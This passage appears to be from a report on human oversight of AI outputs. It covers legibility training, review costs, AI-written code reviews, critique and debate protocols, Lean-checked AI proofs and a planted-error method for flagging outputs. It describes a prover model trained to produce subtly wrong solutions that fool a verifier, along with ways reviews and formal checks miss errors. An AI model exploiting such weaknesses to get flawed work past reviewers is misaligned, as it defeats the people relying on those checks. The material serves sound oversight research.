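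Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to be checkable. A much smaller "verifier" model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model, the "prover", sometimes had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it. After several rounds, people could judge the solutions meant to be correct about as well as those from before any training, and the model solved substantially more problems than before training. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

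Training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to follow. Similarly, in the reading-time results, the strongest model was often a poor stand-in for a person.

The prover that writes wrong solutions could supply planted errors, since the flaws in its solutions grew subtler with each round. The ten evaluators in a pilot also became worse at spotting them. But they saw solutions from the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the trend, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

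Work from 2026 also suggests that training only for correctness makes outputs less legible, but it relies on models as judges. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that such training lowered a legibility score, assigned by another language model, by 2.1 points, while training for faithful reasoning raised it by 1.5. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy, though the evidence on legibility is qualitative and the paper leaves tests on people to future work.

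Researchers mean different things by legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some measure how well a weak verifier can reject bad answers, while others measure whether a reader can follow the reasoning. These measures can give different results, because a fluent argument with one false step is easy to follow but hard to reject.

### The cost of finding an error

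An accurate check may still take too long to be worth doing. A simple measure of this is the checking ratio, the time needed to check an output divided by the time needed to do the task from scratch. A ratio near 1 means a person could have done the task in the time it took to check the output. In GDPval the ratio was about 0.27.

How low the ratio must be depends on how many outputs fail. Let T be the time to do the task afresh, t the time to check an output, and r the share of outputs that reviewers reject and somebody then redoes by hand. If the AI system's own time costs nothing, each task takes t + rT on average. This is less than T only if

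t/T < 1 − r.

The ratio must therefore be lower than the share of outputs that reviewers accept for checking to save time. If reviewers reject 15% of outputs, a ratio of 0.25 saves a lot of time and a ratio of 0.9 saves none.

The ratio says nothing about how many errors the check catches. For that, let p be the share of outputs that are wrong and d the detection rate. A check that takes t hours then costs

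t/(p × d)

hours for each error found. Take a three-hour check that catches 60% of errors, and assume that reviewers also reject 10% of sound outputs:

| For 1,000 outputs | 10% are wrong | 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of checking | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors found | 60 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 4 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 90 | 99 |
| Hours per error found | 50 | 500 |

When the AI system improves, fewer errors get through, but finding each one takes ten times as much work. False alarms also become a bigger problem because, with 1% of outputs wrong, they make up 99 of the 105 rejections. Reviewers who see this week after week have good reason to doubt their own suspicions.

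Hours per error found is also the break-even point for the check. At a 1% error rate, the three-hour check is worth doing only if an average undetected error would do harm equivalent to losing more than 500 hours of work. A fault that charges thousands of customers twice easily exceeds that threshold, but a misaligned button probably doesn't.

The accuracy-time curve shows how much detection improves with longer checking. If a fourth hour per output raises detection from 60% to 65%, each additional error found takes 200 hours of checking when 10% of outputs are wrong, and 2,000 hours when 1% are. The averages over all four hours are about 62 and 615 hours per error found, which would overstate the benefit of the fourth hour.

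### Reviews of AI-written code

Code hosting sites record when someone proposes a change (a "pull request"), who comments on it and when it is merged into the codebase, so code is the best-documented case of people checking AI outputs. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

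*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects and found no recorded review for about 61% of them. Of the 12,975 that had one, agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. People therefore left recorded reviews on only 16% of all the pull requests, although maintainers may have read others without commenting.

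*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026. In every month studied, agent-written changes had a shorter median time to merge than human-written ones.

That difference is easy to over-interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging and more comments, but the overall differences were negligible and the agents' changes tended to be smaller. Averages can also mislead. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes two common outcomes: maintainers either merge the change at once or go through repeated rounds of failed fixes.

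None of these figures measures the effort spent on checking. Time to merge includes nights, weekends and days when nobody looked at the change, and a merge within minutes may mean the code was clear or that nobody read it. A round of review could take two minutes or two hours. To calculate a checking ratio, someone would have to record the minutes reviewers spend reading and testing. To calculate hours per error found, they would also have to follow the merged code long enough to see which changes were faulty.

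### Checking in scientific work

The evidence from science is less detailed but suggests a similar pressure. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify outputs. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are moving to later stages of research.

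These are scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of hypotheses doesn't necessarily mean more hours spent checking. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) complements them with records of actual use, analysing over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. Some of those follow-ups only asked for a clearer explanation, and the chats don't record checks made in a laboratory or with a colleague. So there is good evidence that scientists want more checking, but nobody has yet measured how much of their working week it takes.

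### An economic model of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of checking. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's limited capacity to verify it will become the main constraint on growth. Each task i has two costs. The cost to automate it is

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP)),

where H_i measures how complicated the task is, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private data. The cost to verify the result is

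c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t_fb(i) is the time before the world reveals whether the output was right, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A firm automates a task if c_A is below the wage, and can afford to verify it if c_H is below a budget B. This sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
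| Cheaper to pay a person | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. This gap can understate the danger. If 70% of tasks are cheap to automate, 50% are affordable to verify and 30% are both, the gap is 20 percentage points, but 40% of all tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, meaning they are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the gap as an approximation.

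In the model, automation also reduces people's ability to check. People gain experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and lose a fixed fraction of it over time. Their experience therefore settles at a level proportional to the total time they spend on both. If routine work falls from 50% of people's time to 20% while practice stays at 10%, experience eventually halves, and at a fixed wage each verification costs twice as much. But checking isn't always cheaper with more experienced people. An expert with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more per verification.

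Catalini and colleagues derive all of this from assumptions. They choose the formulas and take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given, without estimating the verification formula from data on reviewers. Their most questionable choice is to make the cost of checking proportional to the delay before the outcome is known. At $100 an hour and an experience level of 2, an investment that takes three years to succeed or fail would cost about $1.3 million to verify, even if an analyst spent only a day on it. They defend this by counting the whole period in which the verifier is liable for an undetected error. That may be reasonable for a venture capitalist, but it doesn't measure the hours a reviewer spends.

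The formula also omits the error rate and the detection rate. It treats a task as either feasible to verify or not, so it cannot represent a three-hour check that catches 60% of errors, or the tenfold rise in review time per error found when the system improves. Researchers could test parts of the model by planting errors. For example, if experienced reviewers reached the same d′ in half the time novices took, that would give an estimate of how much S matters for one kind of work.

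The conclusion that human verification limits growth also depends partly on how verification is defined. When a check becomes mechanical, as when a program runs a set of tests, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. Verification is then by definition the checking that still needs a person, so it is unsurprising that more computing power does not make it cheaper. Whether this remainder is growing or shrinking is an empirical question that the model does not settle. The surveys of scientists are consistent with a verification bottleneck, but also with a temporary shortage of good checking tools.

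### Rare errors and falling vigilance

The earlier review-time example assumed that reviewers catch 60% of errors whether one output in ten is wrong or one in a hundred. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. If detection fell from 60% to 30% as the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, finding each error at the lower rate would take 1,000 hours instead of 500, and reviewers would miss seven errors in every thousand outputs instead of four.

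*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. Users who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents sometimes assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, the same shortcut that misled Wen's evaluators. Over longer periods, people who rarely do the work themselves may lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 for operators of automated machinery. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper gathers evidence from many fields that supports the general concern, but it gives no rate at which a code reviewer's accuracy declines.

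Knowing that an AI system is usually right may also bias how people check its answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a system they knew was correct most of the time. In the second study, everyone could research the answers online, and one group also had guidance from the same model on how to check its claims. The paper concludes that it is difficult to give useful help to people judging answers in this position.

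Time pressure makes checking less accurate. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In Naito's own model, reviewers can keep up only if the number of outputs times the review time per output does not exceed their total time. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito describes this model as uncalibrated, so the 30% is only an illustration.

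A planted-error test in which half the patches are faulty will therefore probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work. But a test with a realistic error rate takes a great deal of reviewing time. At a rate of 1%, a test needs about 5,900 patches to include 59 faulty ones, which is 8,850 hours of review at ninety minutes per patch.

Another method takes less extra work because it uses reviews that people are already doing. It plants a few errors in their normal work and removes any they miss before release. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors over several months and find 9 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the detection rate is 30%, so there were probably about 30 natural errors and reviewers missed 21. If reviewers are only half as likely to catch natural errors, there were about 60 and they missed 51.

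## Checking one claim at a time, or by machine

In planted-error tests, reviewers judge each output as a whole. When an output is too long for that, a person may still be able to answer a narrower question about it. Critics can look for errors and ask the person only whether one alleged error is real, or software can check every step so the person need only read the statement of the result. Both methods let people reach sound verdicts on outputs they could not check unaided, but neither gives them a shorter description from which they could rebuild or predict the output.

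### The post-comprehension regime

The post-comprehension regime described by Marro and colleagues begins when people can no longer reliably do at least one of these things: write hard questions, confirm reference answers or evaluate whole answers. It also begins when difficulty labels lose their meaning because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

The conditions are about tests that compare AI models, but anyone who has to accept or reject a long proof also has to judge a whole answer without a reliable reference.

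Marro and colleagues' solution relies on witnesses. A witness is evidence that proves an error and that someone can check by reading only a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a failing test. For the patch that might charge a customer twice, a witness could be a test that drops the connection during a payment and records two charges. An engineer can run it in a minute without reading the rest of the code. Nobody can produce a comparable witness against the advice to leave the eastern market, at least not before the market has moved. Marro and colleagues accept that their method does not suit every field and that witnesses may not exist for subjective judgements, for example.

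The verifier may leave a witness unresolved but must never uphold an invalid one. If it meets that requirement, an upheld witness proves that the answer is wrong. When critics find no witness, the answer may still be wrong, so Marro and colleagues call it only "critique-resilient" against those critics.

### How a dispute reaches a person

In the protocol, one model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model then looks for faults in both, and a single upheld criticism removes the question. This prevents a model from winning by asking something unanswerable. The other models then answer the surviving questions, and the question's author either accepts each answer or criticises it.

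A critic can claim that an answer is incorrect, that it is too obscure to verify within the budget, or that the question itself is ill-posed. The critic and the answerer may argue for up to five turns each. The models not in the dispute then vote. If they are not unanimous, a person reads the disputed claim, the witness and the debate, and decides. The author wins if a claim of incorrectness or obscurity succeeds, and the answerer wins if it fails.

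In one dispute, a model had called the square root of a sum of squares the "trace norm" of an operator, when it is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Anyone can confirm the error by looking up the two definitions, without following the rest of the answer. Five of the six AI judges upheld the criticism. GPT-3.5 rejected it, although in its written reasons it described the criticism as valid. That one vote was enough to send the claim to a person, so a high escalation rate does not necessarily mean that the outputs are hard to judge.

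Marro and colleagues turn the results into rankings with a statistical model:

P(model b's answer to question i survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_b − α_a − δ_ai)).

Here β_b is the strength of model b as an answerer, α_a is the strength of the question's author a, and δ_ai is the extra difficulty of the question. The author's strength combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at finding errors in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered separating these skills but could not, because a surviving answer looks the same in the data whether the question was easy or the critic missed a mistake.

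### What the experiment measured

Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. That gave 352 questions and, with seven other models to answer each one, 2,464 possible answers.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2,464 |
| Those whose question survived criticism | 1,897 |
| Answers that models actually gave | 1,819 |
| Answers the question's author accepted | 1,201 |
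| Answers the author criticised | 618 |
| Criticisms that AI judges upheld | 566 |
| Criticisms that AI judges rejected | 10 |
| Criticisms that went to people | 44 |

(The last three rows add up to 620 instead of 618, a small inconsistency in the published figures.)

The human work took about 90 hours. People ruled on 186 claims, including disputes about the questions and preliminary trials. If the 90 hours cover all of them, each claim took about 29 minutes, including second and third opinions. Reading all 1,819 answers would have taken about 880 hours, even if a whole answer took no longer than a single claim. But most of the time saved came from letting AI judges decide, since people settled only about 2% of the final results.

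The models' scores as answerers had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores on three recent mathematics competitions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the models scored above 80% on every competition and the other four scored below 30%. A ranking that separated these two groups but ordered the models randomly within each would have an average correlation of 0.76. The scores' predictive accuracy is better evidence. When fitted to some of the questions, they predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome.

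Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98. This was almost inevitable if the models took over only the human decisions, because people had decided so few results. It matters more that even the weakest models usually gave the same verdicts as the people. However, the adjudicators could use language models, so the two sets of verdicts were not fully independent. All the adjudicators also had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could skip questions outside their competence.

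### Obscurity claims

An upheld obscurity claim records that a specified verifier could not check an answer within a specified budget, which is close to the flag we want. It needs neither an answer key nor a complexity score. The share of answers with an upheld obscurity claim would therefore be a ready-made estimate of how often outputs exceed what the evaluator can check.

The published totals do not give this share, because they combine obscurity with incorrectness. Authors won 671 times, but in 78 of those cases the other model had failed to answer. That leaves 593 upheld criticisms, or 33% of the 1,819 answers, so the obscurity rate could be anything from zero to 33%. The critics labeled each criticism "incorrect", "insufficient" or "obscure", so counting the upheld criticisms under each label would give a better figure without a new experiment.

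Even that figure would be weak evidence about human limits, because AI judges alone upheld at least 95% of the successful criticisms, and a model may follow a long calculation that a person cannot finish in ninety minutes. The critics' incentives also distort the count. A critic that finds a definite error has no need to call the answer obscure too, so an answer that is both wrong and unreadable may count only as incorrect. A critic that cannot follow an answer might also accept it, leaving no claim to count.

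Obscurity claims also don't distinguish poor writing from real difficulty. If the answerer supplies a missing step during the debate, that counts as confirming the critic's claim. This rule is fair in a contest between models but unhelpful for measuring evaluators.

Rewriting obscure answers and checking them again would separate poor writing from real difficulty. Suppose evaluators get ninety minutes per proof and find 30 of 200 proofs too obscure to verify. The AI system rewrites those 30, and new evaluators can then judge 18 of them. The other 12 (6% of the total) are much better candidates for a flag than the original 30 (15%). The second round needs new evaluators because the first group would have had twice as long with each proof.

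### Errors that survive criticism

In several further analyses, Marro and colleagues used the judgements of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, as a substitute for ground truth. By this standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but 95% of its verdicts as a critic were right. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

Their figures do not quite support this. They also report an F1 score for each critic, which combines the share of alleged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the critic found. For all eight models, the score is almost exactly what a sample of only alleged errors, with no accepted answers, would give. If so, the 95% means that GPT-3.5 was usually right when it alleged an error. It does not measure how many errors GPT-3.5 missed, so a critic that objected only to glaring mistakes would score very well.

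Comparing surviving answers gives a better idea of what critics missed. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs. Answers from the four strongest models almost never contradicted each other, but GPT-3.5's surviving answers contradicted those of each strong model in 9 of 62 cases, so about one in seven of its surviving answers was probably wrong. The strong models may make fewer errors, but they may also share some, which would not show up as contradictions.

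Even repeated criticism by strong models can miss an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory manuscript in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, an agent system that Liu attributes to a group of collaborators, found an error using an older model. One of its agents proposes errors and another tests each proposal. If the first three systems had been the only critics, the manuscript would have counted as critique-resilient.

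The experiment also covered only mathematics, and a trained person could fully check much of the material, such as a question about the genus of a plane curve and another about the entropy of a standard map on a torus. Known material makes it possible to test the protocol, but the results do not establish that people can still settle disputes reliably when no one understands the subject.

### Doubly-efficient debate

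The idea that a weak judge can settle disputes between stronger systems comes from research on AI debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Suppose one system reports the result of a million-step calculation and another says the result is wrong. Both systems keep a record of every intermediate state. The judge asks each for the state after step 500,000. If the two answers match, the disagreement starts in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating this about twenty times narrows the disagreement to a single step, which the judge can carry out itself.

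As Marro and colleagues explain, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in 2024 that a broad class of problems allows debates of this general kind, in which a judge with limited computation can settle disputes about problems the judge could not solve. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater's work must also stay manageable. In earlier theory, the honest debater could need exponentially more computation than the original task, but the newer protocols require only a polynomial amount, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

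These guarantees hold only if the debaters can break the task into steps the judge can decide, and the honest debater can find the faulty step. If neither debater notices that each retry uses a new idempotency key, the judge has no dispute to settle. Many plans also depend on judgements that do not break down into small factual steps. A judge who settles a dispute about one of a million steps also learns almost nothing about the rest.

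### Proof assistants

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, so it does not need a critic to find the faulty one. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, a small program called the kernel does the checking.

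Until recently, formal proofs took too long to write to be a practical way to check most new results. In Hales' own field, for example, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

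Marro and colleagues argue that AI-written formal proofs only move the problem, because a proof too long to inspect forces people to trust the AI system that wrote it. This is wrong about the steps of the proof, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote them and rejects false steps even from a dishonest author. The objection is much stronger about the statement of the theorem, because the kernel cannot check whether the statement means what people think it means.

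Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so the formal statement is false because a = b = c = 0 is a solution. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody can prove it.

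Slips that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because a proof of the faulty statement can pass the check. Suppose a theorem says that some equation has no smooth solution, but the formal definition of "solution" accidentally includes a condition that nothing can meet. The formal theorem is then trivially true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

An expert can spot the zero in Fermat's theorem at a glance, but some statements take far more work to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Reading the statement properly means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most complicated ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is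 that the proof works, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false. But a working proof would not reveal a definition that makes a theorem trivially true.

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, observes that some kinds of oversight take a small, bounded amount of effort, while others take nearly as much competence as producing the work. Checking a formal statement can be either kind, depending on how much of it rests on definitions experts have already reviewed.

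People also have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of those 290 files do not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume that the main result had a formal proof.

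Comparator, a tool for Lean, can help with part of this work. It takes a file with the statement to prove, a file with the proposed solution, and a list of axioms the proof may use. A person can then concentrate on the statement file and the definitions it uses. Comparator can also run a second, independent kernel, which is a useful precaution because Lean's developers fixed a bug in the original kernel in 2026 that could have let it accept a false proof.

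Checking a very long proof by machine also costs money. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. Compilation succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that, in these equations, a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. The written proof is 166 pages long, and Liu puts the Lean version at about 230,000 lines.

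OpenAI's announcement names no mathematician who had read the proof, but Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. They had good reason to accept the theorem on the first day, before outside experts could have worked through 166 pages.

However, Lean had checked the theorem, not the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the written proof and the Lean proof follow different arguments in places. One step in the written proof is meant to bound the pressure multiplied by the fourth power of a cut-off function, which fades to zero far from the centre. The Lean proof factors out only the second power and reaches its bound differently, without using a published result that the written proof cites. The 166-page written proof is therefore not a translation of what Lean accepted. The Lean check cannot guarantee that the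 written proof is sound, though a mistake in it could leave the theorem intact.

Liu also mentions a dispute about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. More checking by the kernel cannot resolve a dispute like this, so someone has to compare the Lean definitions of a smooth force, a solution and finite energy with the official wording of the problem.

Understanding the proof took much longer than checking it. Lei and Ren wrote *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) to give a "readable and accessible version" of one part of the argument, and say that they make no original mathematical contribution. Part I runs to about 180 pages, longer than OpenAI's entire manuscript. In November they published *Part II* (2026), which covers the remaining part, and *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026),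 a self-contained version whose main argument takes a little over 110 pages.

Two specialists needed roughly two months to produce a full account of a proof that AI had found and formally verified in 105 hours. Their explanation first got longer, as they filled in steps, and then shorter, as they found simpler constructions. This seems to happen often when people compress an explanation, and anyone judging by page count halfway through would have thought the specialists were making it less compressed.

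Results announced on November 20 widened the gap between checking and understanding. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three of them in order of how "digested" they were:

- Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu wrote a human-readable proof, with heavy AI assistance, that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can produce infinite speeds with no outside force.
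- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. Tao found the general strategy clear but thought the paper still needed a proper write-up.
- Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and the proof existed only in Lean.

The ordinary Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state once a library has defined the zeta function, so a specialist can quickly confirm what the Lean file is meant to prove. The proof has about 17 million lines, and Tao could offer only a first impression of how it works. He expected that digesting it would take some time.

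### The unit distance disproof

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. People read the proof in May 2026, before any machine had checked it. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians published a paper verifying the argument on the day OpenAI announced it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

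The nine mathematicians checked the proof and also wrote their own version, which they describe in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) as "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". Generalising a proof is good evidence of understanding, because it requires knowing which assumptions the argument needs. The Jacobian counterexample, by contrast, was easy to check before anyone could explain it.

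The same-day publication does not show how quickly people can read such a proof, since the mathematicians must have seen it before the announcement. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the exposition. An evaluator who received the first draft might have needed longer than the mathematicians did.

Formal proofs came later and also relied on some human checking. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two results from earlier work. The researchers compared the statements of those results with the original sources by hand. Another group's version makes the same two assumptions but has about 33,000 lines, because the two AI systems wrote the proof differently. In a similar example from Hales, pruning reduced a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000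 lines to 200,000.

| Result | Lines of formal proof | Human account |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | 14,831 or about 33,000 | On the day of the announcement |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | about 230,000 | Complete after roughly two months |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force | about 600,000 | Strategy clear, full write-up still to come |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Since the 1990s |
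| Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million | Only a short note at release |

Fermat's Last Theorem is the exception to the table's pattern that longer formal proofs are harder to understand. Mathematicians had understood a proof of the theorem for about thirty years before anyone produced the 13-million-line formal version. Much of the length of a formal proof comes from background results that the library lacks and specialists already know, so an evaluator can't tell from a line count which proofs people will be able to follow.

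## Setting the threshold at which an output is flagged

A company can use planted errors to learn which AI outputs its reviewers may judge on their own. Suppose an AI system writes changes to the company's internal reporting tools, and the company wants to know which changes need more than an ordinary review.

### From a tolerable miss rate to a flag

The company first specifies the evaluator and the question. One engineer from the reporting team, working for up to 45 minutes with a debugger but no AI assistant, must decide whether a change can put a wrong total in a report. Accountants usually notice wrong totals within a month, so the company will accept a detection rate as low as 75% for faulty changes. It also wants engineers to reject no more than a quarter of sound changes, because an engineer could catch every error by rejecting every change. It sets both limits before seeing any results,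 so that it can't choose them to fit the engineers' performance.

Next, the company draws 600 changes at random from the system's recent work, including any that look unreadable, and gives each a complexity score that is easy to compute. The score is the number of bits a small language model needs to encode the change, with the surrounding code as context. The company sorts the changes by score and divides them into four bands of 150. It also sets these boundaries before testing, because moving one past a single missed error could turn a failing band into a passing one.

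The company then picks 40 changes from each band, and experts who have several days to check them confirm that they are sound. Someone plants one error in each of 20 of the 40 changes in every band. The errors resemble faults that reached users in the past, and every band gets the same mix of types, because a band could otherwise fail just because its errors were subtler. Planting an error can alter a change's score, so the company rescores the faulty changes and replaces any that have moved to another band.

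Each engineer reviews changes from all four bands in random order, without knowing which ones are faulty. The answer "I cannot tell", which includes a complaint that the code is too obscure to verify, counts as a missed error on a faulty change and as a rejection on a sound one. The 160 reviews take up to 120 hours and give these results:

| Code length | Planted errors caught | 95% Wilson interval | Sound changes rejected | Decision |
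|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 bits | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% | 1 of 20 | Pass |
| 1,000 to 3,000 bits | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | 0 of 20 | Pass |
| 3,000 to 8,000 bits | 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% | 1 of 20 | Flag |
| Over 8,000 bits | 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% | 4 of 20 | Flag |

The Wilson interval gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If p is the share of errors caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96, the interval is

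[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For 19 of 20, this gives (1.046 ± 0.135)/1.192, or 76% to 99%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 85% to 105%, although a proportion can't exceed 100%.

A band passes if the lower end of its interval is at least 75%. The engineers caught 85% of the errors in changes of 3,000 to 8,000 bits, but the company still flags that band because engineers with a true rate of only 70% would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The company also flags changes over 8,000 bits, although the interval there reaches 78%, so the engineers' true rate could be adequate. The rule flags every band where the company cannot show that detection is adequate, which makes sense when a missed error is worse than an extra review. The limit on false alarms works the same way. One rejection in 20 gives an interval of 1% to 24%,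 which just passes.

This rule is hard on small samples. A band whose true detection rate is exactly 75% has only a 2.4% chance of passing, but many good bands fail as well:

| Planted errors in the band | Catches needed to pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 85% | Chance if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 18% | 39% |
| 40 | 36 | 26% | 63% |
| 60 | 52 | 44% | 86% |
| 100 | 84 | 67% | 98% |

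With 20 errors per band, the company will flag a lot of work that its engineers can judge well enough. It could plant 40 new errors in the band from 3,000 to 8,000 bits and pass the band if they catch at least 36. It should judge the new batch separately from the first and decide in advance how many retests to allow, because each one gives a weak band another chance to pass by luck. Testing several bands also makes it more likely that a weak one passes. If all four had a true detection rate of 75%, there would be a 9% chance that at least one passed.

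Stricter standards cost much more. The payment patches, where engineers may miss only one fault in twenty, would need at least 73 planted errors in each band, with every one caught. (The earlier figure of 59 came from a one-sided bound, which accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a band instead of 2.5%.)

A flag means that one engineer with 45 minutes isn't enough, not that the output is rejected. The company can then repeat the test on the flagged bands with three hours per change, with two engineers, or with versions that the AI system has rewritten more clearly.

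### Comparing the score with length and confidence

The score seems to work, since 11 of the 12 missed errors were in changes over 3,000 bits. But a line count is trivial to compute and might have worked as well. To find out, the company sorts the same 80 faulty changes by line count, and then by the engineers' confidence in their verdicts.

One way to compare the three predictors is to repeatedly pick one missed error and one caught error at random and count how often each predictor ranks the missed one as harder. A useless predictor does this 50% of the time and a perfect one 100%. If both errors fall in the same quarter of the list, they are tied and count as half.

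| Changes sorted by | Errors missed in each quarter, from easiest to hardest | Missed error ranked as harder |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity score | 1, 0, 3, 8 | 79% |
| Number of lines | 1, 1, 3, 7 | 75% |
| Engineer's confidence, highest first | 2, 2, 3, 5 | 62% |

The score's lead over length depends on where a single missed error falls. With 12 misses, each of these percentages is uncertain by about 16 points either way. Distinguishing predictors this close would take about a hundred misses, which would mean planting nearly 700 errors at the same miss rate.

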